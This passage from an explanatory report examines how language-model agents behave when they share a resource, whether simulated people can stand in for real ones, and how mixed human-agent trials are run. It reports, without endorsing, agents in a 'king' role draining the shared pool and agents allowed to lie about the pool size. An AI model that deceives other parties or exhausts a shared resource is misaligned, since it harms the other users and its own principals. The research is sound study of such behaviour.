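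In the first version, all four agents choose at the same time. In the second, one of them, the boss, chooses last and sees what the others took. In the third, a king chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

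| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the boss with a king is close to an ideal test because, apart from the role names, it changes only the limit on how much one agent can take. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run under a boss and lost it in every run under a king. Five runs is a small sample, but such a complete reversal is hard to attribute to chance. Borah tested five more models and found the same general decline, though Gemini-3.1-Flash, like GPT-4o, preserved the pool under a king in every run.

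The rule let the king hurt the other agents, but by taking too much the king also lowered its own score, so greed doesn't fully explain its behavior. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes it all, it earns 25 points and the game ends. If it takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and the king earns 20 points in that round and in each later one, for a total of 240. In groups of GPT-4o-mini, the king took so much that the game ended early, and all four agents together earned only 42 points.

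The study's efficiency score can rank a group that earned less above one that earned more. It compares the group's total take with $720, which is $60 a round for 12 rounds. But the agents also earn points for what they leave, and they would earn the most, 1,440 points, by taking nothing. Among equal agents, Llama has a perfect efficiency of 1.0 with 920 points, while GPT-4o has 0.81 with 1,052.

### Four rules that make cooperation pay

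Each of these experiments changed one kind of rule in one kind of game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rules across four games and six models. In the simplest game, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A selfish player therefore never cooperates. In the plain versions of the games, the models behaved the same way, whatever their size and whether or not they reasoned before answering.

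With repetition, the same players meet again, as in the farmers' agreement. Here a betrayer gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. With reputation, players meet new partners each time, but those partners can see their past behavior.

A mediator is a third party that chooses for a player according to a published plan. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it and refuse if only one does. A player who uses it then gets 2 points if the other does too, compared with 1 for playing alone, and risks nothing if the other doesn't. Drivers who let the same navigation system route them are in a similar position. A mediator could be a person, a fixed program or an AI that allocates the resource. It could also tell a few agents to go elsewhere, spreading them out as different numbers did for some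 models choosing between two servers.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement that a lone defector pays the other player 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 points instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The contract works like the toll at the well, except that the payment goes to the injured party and no authority has to calculate it.

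Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can sustain better outcomes among purely selfish players. In practice, the rules differed a great deal, and contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation under repetition fell sharply when a player's partners varied. The researchers also simulated populations in which the models that earned more became more common. This pressure raised cooperation under the four rules, whereas in the games without these rules it would be expected to favour agents that never cooperate.

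The proof shows that a good outcome is possible, but players may not reach it. In the simple game, both players ignoring the mediator is also an equilibrium. The games also have only two or three players and no resource that can run out. A contract among a hundred anonymous assistants would be harder to set up than one between two agents, because someone would have to identify the assistants, count their requests and collect the payments.

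### Should agents have to behave well without rules?

One could argue that agents should be judged only under the rules they will meet. Selfish farmers waste 36% of what the well could earn them when there is no toll and nothing when the toll is right, so a bad score without a toll is weak evidence of how they would do with one. Tewolde and colleagues add that prompting or training agents to be considerate depends on the goodwill of every user and developer. A good contract also works for agents whose users want them to be selfish.

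But rules are often missing, and they can be wrong or go away. The defaults stopped working as soon as the researchers removed them, and the toll was useless in a season when water lost half its value. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with a boss would not have known how it would behave as a king. The assistants on the clinic's booking system have no contract, mediator or way to talk, so the way they behave without rules is the way they behave in practice.

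"Good enough" is hard to define in such a place. A modest standard is that an agent should serve its own user at least as well as a competent selfish player would. This requires no altruism, yet the king that ended its own income would fail it, as would the o3-mini agents that punished one another until they earned less than if everyone had free-ridden. But the standard would not protect a large commons. With a hundred farmers at the well, competent selfish play earns 4% of the best total, so agents could meet the standard and still ruin the well. To prevent that, either the agents must hold back more than their users' interests require or somebody has to set a rule.

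The two tests therefore suit different people. The clinic controls its booking system, so it should test assistants under the limits and charges it plans to use, then again without them in case they fail. The developer of an assistant that will use thousands of services can't choose their rules, so it first needs the result without rules. If the assistant behaves well only when it is charged, the developer should tell the services that have no charge.

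## Checking simulated people against real people

Fifty people use the clinic's booking system alongside the hundred assistants, so a simulation with only AI agents leaves out a third of the users. To test a mixed group, in which people and agents use the same resource, many researchers use programs as stand-ins for the people because hiring participants for every run is slow. The results transfer well, meaning that they hold with real people or in a deployed system, only if the stand-ins behave enough like the people they replace.

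### Two kinds of stand-in

Researchers train some simulated players on records of human play. Each model learns to predict what a participant did next from what the participant saw in each round. This takes data from hundreds of games with real people, and the model can play only the game it was trained on.

Others are general language models that a researcher tells to act as a participant, sometimes with an age, a job or a personality. They need no human data and can play any game that fits in a prompt. But Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, so they may not decide as people do.

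### What has to agree

Group averages, such as how much people take or how long the resource lasts, are the easiest to compare. But two groups with the same average can behave very differently, so a tester should also compare how much individuals vary and how each person reacts to what just happened.

A group's behavior depends on how much its members' limits vary, as well as on the average limit. Suppose fifty people are trying to book an appointment and give up after four refusals on average. If everyone's limit is exactly four, they all leave together after the fourth refusal. If their limits range evenly from one to seven, about seven people leave after each refusal, and each departure makes room for those who remain.

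The fishery from earlier, where five users who take 2 units each keep the stock at 50, shows why response rules matter. Records of that group fit both a stand-in that always takes 2 units and one that takes 4% of the stock at the start of each round, since 4% of 50 is 2. If an AI agent that takes 3 units replaces one of the five users, the fishery runs out in the 22nd round when the other four are stand-ins that always take 2, but the stock falls to about 42 and stays there when they take 4%. The records aren't enough to tell which prediction is right, because they only cover rounds when the stock was 50.

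### Virtual players that predicted real groups

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that simulated people can stand in for real ones. In its game, four players share a pool that holds at most 200 units. Each round, an allocator divides the pool among the players, who decide how much of their share to keep and how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%, up to the limit of 200. If the pool starts full and each player keeps two sevenths of their share (about 29%), the pool refills completely and the group earns about 57 units a round. A player who keeps more earns more in that round, but the pool shrinks.

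The researchers wanted an allocator that would maximise the players' total earnings. They recorded 537 games people played under many different allocation rules, then trained neural networks on these records to imitate a player. Each network received nine numbers: the four shares on offer, what each player gave back in the previous round, and the size of the pool. It kept a memory of earlier rounds and predicted how much the player would give back. An AI allocator then practised on groups of these virtual players, using reinforcement learning. Finally, the researchers tested the allocator on new people.

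The first experiment had 160 groups, with 40 under each of four rules. The equal rule gave every player a quarter of the pool. Players could keep everything and still get a full share next time, and only 5% of groups lasted all 40 rounds. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what players had given back in the previous round. Anyone who gave back nothing received nothing, so they had nothing to give back later and were permanently excluded. Under this rule, 60% of groups lasted, but none kept all four players. Under a mixture of these two rules, 30% of groups lasted.

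Total earnings under the AI allocator were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three, and were split more equally among players. The pool lasted in 65% of groups, and in more than half of those all four players were still in the game. The allocator usually cut off players who gave back nothing for one to five rounds, then drew them back in with a generous share.

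The virtual players predicted these results closely. Koster and colleagues compared simulated and real games on total earnings, inequality, the number of players still receiving a share, and the round in which the pool ran out. The two sets of games overlapped in both average and spread on every measure under all four rules.

A later experiment was a harder test, because it used a rule that was not in the training records. The researchers wanted something simple enough to explain to players. Their rule divides a low pool in proportion to what players gave back, and a nearly full one more equally. They tried about a hundred versions on the virtual players and kept the one with the highest earnings. In that version, the fraction of the pool that players share equally is

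(pool/200)²²

which is 10% when the pool holds 180 units and 32% when it holds 190. The virtual players predicted that this rule would do about as well as the AI allocator and much better than the proportional rule. New groups of people confirmed both predictions. Stand-ins that merely reproduced past averages would have given no basis for either.

### Why the predictions held

The virtual players learned from the same game they had to predict, with the same pool, growth rate and number of players. The data was ample, with up to 86,000 human decisions, and the outcomes were mostly within the range it covered. In 234 of the 537 games, people had played under an early version of the AI allocator, so the data included reactions to a similar allocator.

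Koster and colleagues note that the final allocator could make offers unlike any in the records, so the overlap was only partial. The simple rule was also new, although in any single round it mixed equal and proportional shares much as the recorded rules had.

Some predictions went well beyond what the researchers could check. In simulation, games under the AI allocator lasted 271 rounds on average, but the first three experiments with people stopped at 40 rounds. The virtual players also predicted only how much a player would give back, so the researchers needed a questionnaire to learn that people preferred the simple rule to the AI allocator and thought it fairer.

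The virtual players never quit either, because the researchers removed the roughly 10% of games in which somebody dropped out. Giving up is an important part of how people behave on a booking system, so a tester would have to keep the records of people who gave up.

A large operator could afford this approach. Participants earned about £15 an hour in sessions of 15 to 35 minutes, so paying them for 537 games would cost roughly £8,000 to £19,000. Paying them to check one rule with 40 groups would cost £600 to £1,400.

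### The right average from the wrong individuals

Language models told to act as participants have a much weaker record. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine open models with people from an earlier experiment on cooperation in networks. In each round, every participant chose whether to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once. A cooperator earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10, while nobody earned anything from a neighbour who defected. One network was a regular grid of 625 participants with four neighbours each. The other had 604 participants with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In further runs, participants' neighbours changed every round.

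The nine models behaved very differently from one another, and Llama 4's average cooperation rate was closest to people's. In its groups, as in human groups, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off. The table shows the share of rounds in which participants cooperated and the standard deviation between participants.

| Network | Average, people | Average, Llama 4 | Spread, people | Spread, Llama 4 |
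|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

On the fixed lattice, the spread in cooperation rates among agents was less than half that among people, and even this may overstate how much the agents differed from one another. Over 50 rounds, the cooperation rates of identical agents that each cooperate with probability 0.29 would have a standard deviation of about 0.064 by chance alone. Giving the agents different personas or different amounts of randomness barely changed the results. Agents using a second model, Qwen3, also varied less than people.

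The simulated spread was much closer to the human spread on the fixed uneven network, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbours face a different situation from agents with 16. Results on this network also show how a combined score can mislead. The distance between the human and simulated distributions was 0.091, the same as the gap between their averages. Identical coin-tossers, with the coin weighted to the human average, scored better at 0.074, even though they differ from one another only by luck.

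The agreement on averages is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers picked Llama 4 because it came closest to people's average on the lattice, so its result there isn't an independent test.

The agents' response rules differed more from people's. The researchers estimated how likely participants were to cooperate, given their own last choice and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. On the fixed lattice, the agents' probability of cooperating again after cooperating differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, their response to cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose by coin toss cut the 39-point error to 25 points but left the response after defecting reversed.

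In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call the lack of variety among simulated people an "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had checked how much the simulated people varied. Most of those that did found less variety than among real people. Wu and colleagues accept that some questions, such as whether an equilibrium exists, can be studied with little variety.

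### Groups that overcorrect

Agents that share fixed capacity often react to the same signal, such as a report that a server was too busy. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a simple version of this situation using a game in which players can't talk. Each player privately picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. If three players learn that the total is 30 too low and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60.

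When players knew the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while language-model groups corrected about 139%. At those rates, a human group that started 100 too low would be 23 too low after one round and 5 too low after two, and a language-model group would be 39 too high and then 15 too low.

People also changed their numbers less as they approached the target. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, so fewer players had to coordinate. No language-model agent did this in any condition.

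Comparing averages could have missed these differences. In groups of four to seven that knew the size of the error, people needed 8.7 rounds on average and DeepSeek-V3 needed 8.1 when prompted to reason first. People also needed 0.6 to 0.9 fewer rounds with each further game of the same type, while most models hardly improved, so a model that matches people in the first game may no longer match them by the fifth.

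The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may coordinate better, but they would be better stand-ins for people only if they also reacted as people do.

### Errors in both directions

Two studies of shared resources suggest that testers can't correct their results by assuming a consistent bias, such as that language models are always greedier than people.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of language models collecting apples from trees that regrow, under increasingly severe disruptions. Human groups usually finished with apples left, whether or not they could talk. The language-model groups used up everything before step 250. The researchers then designed a harder, 1,000-step version with slower regrowth, but ran it only with people because the models had never made the resource last long enough.

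Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, found an error in the other direction. Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers in Port of Mars, a game in which settlers pursue their own goals while maintaining shared infrastructure. In the main runs, 81% of its settlements survived, significantly more than in recent studies with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may be inherently considerate, or that its agents did better because they held a meeting every round.

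The same study shows how one good match can mislead. An earlier experiment had sorted human players into four groups by cultural outlook. Slumbers and colleagues gave agents descriptions of these outlooks, then compared the agents with the human players in each group. They compared how often each used "dirty cards", which earn a player points but damage the infrastructure, and how much each spent on the infrastructure.

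| Outlook | Dirty cards, people | Dirty cards, model | Spending, people | Spending, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

The four simulated groups ranked in the same order as the human groups on dirty cards, but four groups can rank in only 24 orders, so one match could be luck. On spending, the human groups hardly differed, while the model's communitarians spent about twice as much as its individualists. The communitarian agents had instructions to put the community first, which encouraged this difference. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only two of the four tests they list for human likeness. They had no records of human conversations, so they couldn't check whether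 readers could tell the agents' messages from people's.

### Checks to run before trusting a stand-in

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six conditions for a valid simulation of human groups: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, agents' unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and comparison with real human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a language model's answers can replace those of participants. The following procedure is based on both papers and the results above. Its first three steps need no human data.

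| Step | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Show the model its instructions and ask what the study is testing | The model recognises a textbook game and may act out the expected result |
| 2. Remove any hint about how to behave, then try the opposite hint | The instructions produce the result |
| 3. Check that stand-ins see what people would see and remember earlier rounds | Missing reactions, or no learning |
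| 4. Compare averages, spread and response rules with people in the same game | Wrong level, too little variety or wrong reactions |
| 5. Repeat step 4 on versions of the game that played no part in choosing the model or prompt | A match that comes from selection or memorised results |
| 6. Make the change under study with both people and stand-ins | Errors that grow or shrink with the change |
| 7. Run a weighted coin and a simple rule in the same game | A language model that predicts no better than either |

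Models recognizing the experiment is a particular problem in studies of shared resources, because textbooks describe these games so often. *The PIMMUR Principles* includes an audit of 576 simulation studies, in which six recent models read the agents' instructions and tried to guess the study's purpose. Among studies of public goods and common-pool resources with enough information to judge, only 10.5% had a purpose that more than half of the models failed to guess.

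Recognising a game can change how a model plays it. In a simulation of friendships and feuds, hiding the simulation's purpose from the model reduced the share of textbook outcomes by 26 percentage points. Testers can make recognition less likely by rewording the game, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did by naming the two choices "green" and "brown", or by using a little-known game such as Port of Mars.

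Removing a hint from the agents' instructions can also change the result. In one study of fake news, the instructions told agents to show confirmation bias. When the audit reran the study without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. The audit reran five studies in all, none of them about a shared resource, and in most of them the reported effect shrank or vanished.

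For step 5, Hullman and colleagues describe a method in which the tester lists possible versions of the game, for example with different numbers of players and resource sizes. The tester then draws some versions at random, uses some of those to choose a prompt and measures accuracy on the rest. The result applies to every version on the list but not to other games. Such tests are rare. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios.

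Step 6 is necessary because small errors can badly distort an effect. Suppose people take 2.0 units each without an assistant in the group and 2.4 with one, while stand-ins take 2.1 and 2.3. Both stand-in figures are within 5% of the real ones, but they put the assistant's effect at 0.2 units instead of 0.4.

Simulated people can even respond in the opposite direction from real people. Real people contribute more to a shared project when they have the option to punish one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that this option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. Simulated people can also show effects that real people don't. In a large comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But,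 depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

The benchmark also shows why the procedure should include a simple rule. When people repeatedly contribute to a shared project, they usually give less over time. A rule that contributes more when others do reproduced this decline, with contributions falling from 48% of each player's money to 7%, but ten of eleven language models did not. A second simple model, which learns from its own rewards, also failed to reproduce the decline. In a repeated two-player game, however, it cooperated in 42% of rounds, which is within the human range, while no language model's cooperation rate was in that range. Simple rules therefore also need to be checked against people in each game.

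### When the stand-ins fail a check

A tester can sometimes use a small human sample to correct measurable errors in results from simulated people, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Suppose simulated people take 3.0 units on average across 1,000 cases. The tester also runs 50 of these cases, picked at random, with real people. In those 50 cases, the real people take 2.4 units on average and the simulated people take 2.9. The simulated average is 0.5 too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 cases is 2.5. If the errors vary greatly from case to case, the 1,000 simulated cases add little to what the 50 human ones already show.

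On a shared resource, each of the 50 cases must be a whole group, because what one person takes depends on what the others took. The correction applies only to the conditions under which the human sample was collected, and people may behave differently once AI agents join them. If simulated people match real people on average but vary too little, Wu and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to broad patterns in the group.

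A tester with no human data can still run several simple simulated people that cover the range of plausible behavior. In the fishery, an agent that takes 4 units a round eventually empties the stock whether the four people always take 2 units or take 4% of the stock. The tester can reject that agent without knowing which rule is more realistic. An agent that takes 3 units empties the stock under only one of the rules, so the tester has to find out whether real people take less as the stock falls before judging that agent.

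## Running trials in which people and agents share the resource

Simulated people are trained on records of human play, which rarely show how people behave alongside AI agents. A mixed trial lets the tester observe this directly. The tester recruits people, assigns each seat, or place in the game, to a person or an agent, and records what both do. Such trials are slow and cost money, so it helps to settle the design before recruiting anyone.

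### Choices to make before recruiting

A trial should test several values of the agent share, which is the fraction of seats that agents hold, because people can often make up for a few agents, but only up to a point. Suppose 20 drivers choose between two equal roads and all the agents take the same one. The people can still produce an even split if there are ten agents or fewer, but not if there are 15, because only five drivers are left to take the other road.

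The tester also has to decide what to tell participants about the agents. A realistic trial would announce that agents are present without identifying them, since people using the clinic's booking system might know that some requests come from assistants but not which ones. Some researchers instead describe the same program to one group as a person and to another as an AI, which isolates the effect of the label. This involves deceiving participants, and some don't believe what they are told.

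Scripted agents follow a fixed rule, so the tester knows exactly what people were responding to. But they can't show how a language model would behave in their place. A trial meant to predict what will happen in deployment needs to use the model that will be deployed, with the same instructions. Testers also need to record the model's version and the date of the trial, because the provider may change the model later.

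People should be paid for pursuing the same goal that the agents are instructed to pursue. For example, people shouldn't be paid for shortening their own trips if the agents are told to shorten everyone's. In their two-road study, Ezaki and colleagues paid each person £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 that grew as that person's average travel time fell. A person who cut their average from 62 minutes to 44 earned 45 pence more. By this formula, the 240 people in the mixed groups earned about £1,300 in total.

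The number of groups matters more than the number of people. Twenty people who share two roads for 40 rounds make hundreds of choices, but they react to one another, so the group counts as one observation. If a tester compares groups with few and many agents in matched sets, and the number of agents makes no difference, each set is equally likely to show harm or benefit from adding agents. The probability that all n sets show harm is then 1/2ⁿ. With four sets this is 1 in 16, which is too high to meet the usual 5% threshold. It falls to 1 in 32 with five sets and 1 in 256 with eight.

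Finally, the trial needs control groups of only people and control groups of only agents, with the same group size, messages and number of rounds as the mixed groups. The tester can use their results to predict what a mixed group would do if neither side changed its behaviour. If the mixed groups' results differ from that prediction, this suggests that at least one side adapted. The tester should run the control and mixed groups on the same days and assign participants to them at random, because participants can differ from week to week, as models do.

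### Keeping a live group together

A group experiment needs everyone online at once, and one person leaving can disrupt the session for the rest. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ended a group's session whenever one of its three people dropped out. Of the 310 people who began, 246 completed the main game. At the same dropout rate, this rule would end about four in five 20-person sessions.

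When a driver was absent, Ezaki and colleagues repeated that driver's last choice so the group could continue. This saved the data but put a few people on a road they hadn't chosen that time. In the mixed groups, 93 of 9,360 decisions timed out and six people left permanently. The researchers found that leaving out the repeated choices barely changed the results.

Software can do much of the work of running these trials. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform on which people and language-model agents can take part in the same live experiment. Participants wait in a lobby until enough have arrived for the researcher to move them into groups. The researcher can see who is inactive, send an attention check and replace anyone who doesn't respond. The platform also calculates payments and can slow an agent's chat messages to human typing speed, a setting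 its developers added after newer, faster models began to dominate conversations.

In the platform's first 12 months of public use, researchers created 597 experiments and participants entered 9,195 times. People passed 395 of the 527 attention checks. Few of the experiments resembled the trials a tester would need. Of the 222 experiments created in the last six months of that period, 28 included a set-up for AI participants, and 165 were trial versions that nobody joined.

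### One sentence that filled a road

Before involving people, Ezaki and colleagues ran the two-road game with 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. The average trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. On each of 60 mornings, each agent saw which roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, then chose a road.

The researchers varied only the morning traffic broadcast. One version named the road that had been less crowded the day before. Another added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road, which might then become congested. The table shows the median of ten runs for each version.

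| Morning broadcast | Average trip (minutes) | Agents changing road each morning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 66% |
| Tip naming the emptier road | 64 | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road each morning. Any one of them could have saved about 69 minutes by switching roads while the others did not. But each morning's broadcast predicted that the empty road would fill up, so the agents stayed away from it. None of the ten runs had recovered by the 100th morning.

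Neither slow nor fast trips led agents to correct the mistake. In smaller runs with 20 agents, agents that had just had a slow trip switched roads only 3% of the time. The few that tried the empty road and had a fast trip almost always went back to the crowded one the next morning.

Without any broadcast, the agents made the opposite mistake, with about the same effect on travel time. Nearly all of them moved to whichever road had been emptier, so the crowd changed roads every day. A much simpler program kept a running estimate of each road's travel time and chose between them with some randomness, usually taking the faster one. It averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast.

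The agents' stated reasons are consistent with them trying to outguess one another. In one run with the warning, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Stated reasons are weak evidence, but the agents' responses to new broadcasts also fit this explanation. When the researchers introduced the warning halfway through a run, no agent chose the emptier road the next morning.

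Replacing the warning with the previous day's travel times changed the agents' choices just as quickly. On the first morning, 96% to 100% of them took the empty road, so trips still averaged 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes between the 36th and 50th mornings.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. Yesterday's travel times alone led about 70% of agents to the emptier road, while the warning led only about 4% there. If 30% of agents receive the warning and the rest receive the times, the expected share is

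0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%

which is an even split. With 12 of 50 agents warned, trips averaged 63.5 minutes, compared with 71 when all the agents saw only the times. An operator could therefore reduce crowding by varying its messages, but only if it knew how each model responded to them.

The wording of the warning also mattered. One rewording had the same effect as the original, but another cut the average trip to 83 minutes. Adding yesterday's travel times to the original warning cut the average to 86 minutes.

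### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and with reasoning switched on. The table gives averages over five runs. The researchers called a run "frozen" if the drivers were very unevenly split, few changed roads, and the same road stayed busier for at least ten mornings in a row.

| Model | Reasoning | Tip only | Tip and warning | Frozen runs with warning |
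|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 65.2 | 94.0 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Medium | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |

Every average in the table is longer than the 60.8 minutes that 50 drivers would need if they chose roads by coin toss. Haiku and Gemini already avoided the emptier road when they received just the tip, so the warning had less room to do harm. It added only three minutes for Haiku and five for Gemini, but these small increases don't show that they handled the warning well.

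The count of frozen runs can also be misleading, because it depends on a sharp cut-off. Three of Haiku's five runs with the warning were very lopsided but narrowly missed being counted as frozen, because the share of agents changing roads each morning was slightly above the 20% limit. Travel times are more informative than the count.

Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's results but made GPT-6 Luna's much worse. At medium effort, Luna's default, all ten of its runs froze, including the five with only the tip. Its agents apparently predicted, even without a warning, that others would follow the tip.

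### Twelve groups of people

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether people would run into the same problem. They recruited 240 people for 12 groups of 20, which played for 40 mornings. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the six groups that saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 minutes in the six that saw the tip and warning. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

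People averaged 62.0 minutes, the same as a group of 20 would by tossing coins. With the warning, people chose the emptier road 51% of the time on average, but unlike coin-tossers, individuals differed widely and fairly consistently in how often they chose it. Eleven of 120 people chose it on fewer than a tenth of mornings, and nine chose it on at least nine tenths. Among 100 agents given the same message, 98 chose it on fewer than a tenth.

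Many people also reasoned as the agents seemed to. Of the 119 people who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected drivers to switch, while 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster. These two habits largely offset each other, as the opposing crowds do in the minority game. This variety is a plausible explanation for the even split, but the experiment didn't test it.

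The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. Their prompt included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information, which people didn't receive. That instruction may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another, but it can't be the whole cause, because agents with the same instruction and only the tip averaged 64 minutes. A cleaner test would include the instruction for both groups or neither.

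### People and agents on the same roads

For the mixed trial, Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups of 20 drivers, each with 5, 10 or 15 GPT-5.4-mini agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning. People knew that some drivers were AI agents but not how many or which, and the agents weren't told about the people.

The table gives average trip times in minutes. The last column roughly estimates a group's average if people had kept choosing the emptier road 51% of the time and agents 3% of the time, as they did when tested separately. The estimate applies the travel-time formula to the study's prediction and assumes that everyone chooses independently.

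| Agents among 20 drivers | People's trips | Agents' trips | Whole group | People choosing the emptier road | Whole group if nobody adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% | 64 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% | 70 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% | 80 |

With five or ten agents, the group did about as well as a group of people. But at ten agents, the agents were already taking nine minutes longer than people, which a tester who looked only at group averages would have missed. At 15 agents, the gap was 37 minutes.

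People adapted by moving to the road that the agents avoided. If all five agents take one road, an even split needs ten of the 15 people (67%) on the other, and the actual share was 65%. With ten or 15 agents, all the people would have to take the emptier road. They came closer to this with 15 agents, probably because the last person to switch then saves 44 minutes, compared with 4 minutes when there are ten agents.

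People also needed time to learn. In groups with 15 agents, they chose the emptier road 62% of the time in the second to fifth rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. This was easy to learn because the same road stayed emptier throughout. Across the mixed groups, people switched roads after 73% of slow trips but only 22% of fast ones. In the all-human groups with the warning, they switched after 47% of slow trips and 43% of fast ones, so the last trip made little difference to whether they switched.

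People could learn this without knowing what percentage of drivers were agents. Their average guess at the end was 63% when the true figure was 25%, 67% when it was 50%, and 69% when it was 75%.

People's adaptation shortened trips for both people and agents, despite the 37-minute gap between them. If people hadn't adapted in the groups with 15 agents, their trips would have averaged about 61 minutes and the agents' about 87. By leaving the crowded road, people saved themselves about 18 minutes and the agents about 6.

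The agents' own avoidance made their trips longer. With 15 drivers on one road and five on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44. None of the 240 agents averaged less than an hour, compared with 129 of the 240 people. If these had been real assistants, their users would have spent longer in traffic than the people who drove for themselves. The next step is to turn such differences into a score for the agent, which requires separate averages for agents and people.

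### How much weight the mixed groups can bear

The main statistical test was whether the split between the roads became more uneven as the agent share rose. It did in all eight blocks, which were matched sets of groups with one group at each agent share. If the blocks were independent, a result this consistent would occur by chance with a probability of 1 in 256.

The blocks may not have been fully independent. The researchers first recruited people in four sessions, each meant to supply two blocks. If each pair of blocks counts as one observation, only four observations remain, and even a perfect result would have a 1 in 16 probability of occurring by chance. Because of a server fault and unfilled groups, the researchers completed six of the 24 groups on later days, after they had seen results from the others. These six groups gave similar results, and every group with 15 agents was more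 uneven than every group with fewer.

That ordering was nearly inevitable, because if 15 agents take one road, the split can't be more even than 15 to 5, whatever people do. The more interesting finding is that people moved to the other road, though this part of the analysis was descriptive.

Recruitment order is a more awkward problem. The researchers filled the groups that needed the most people first, so those with many agents may have drawn people who arrived later or waited longer. The controls also ran at other times. The all-agent core runs took place in August, the all-human groups played from 1 to 6 September, and the mixed groups played from 14 to 17 September. Differences in who took part could explain a small difference between these groups, but they are unlikely to explain a 37-minute gap between people and agents in the same group.

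The study is a weaker guide to other situations because all the agents in its mixed groups were GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, and they received the message they had the most trouble with. Nobody has run mixed groups in this game with reasoning agents or with the tip alone.

The game also made adaptation easy, because it had only two identical roads and drivers learned their travel time after every choice. People using the clinic's booking system have no empty second system to move to when the assistants crowd the first. In a fishery, people might respond to greedy agents by catching more before the fish run out, which would deplete the stock faster.

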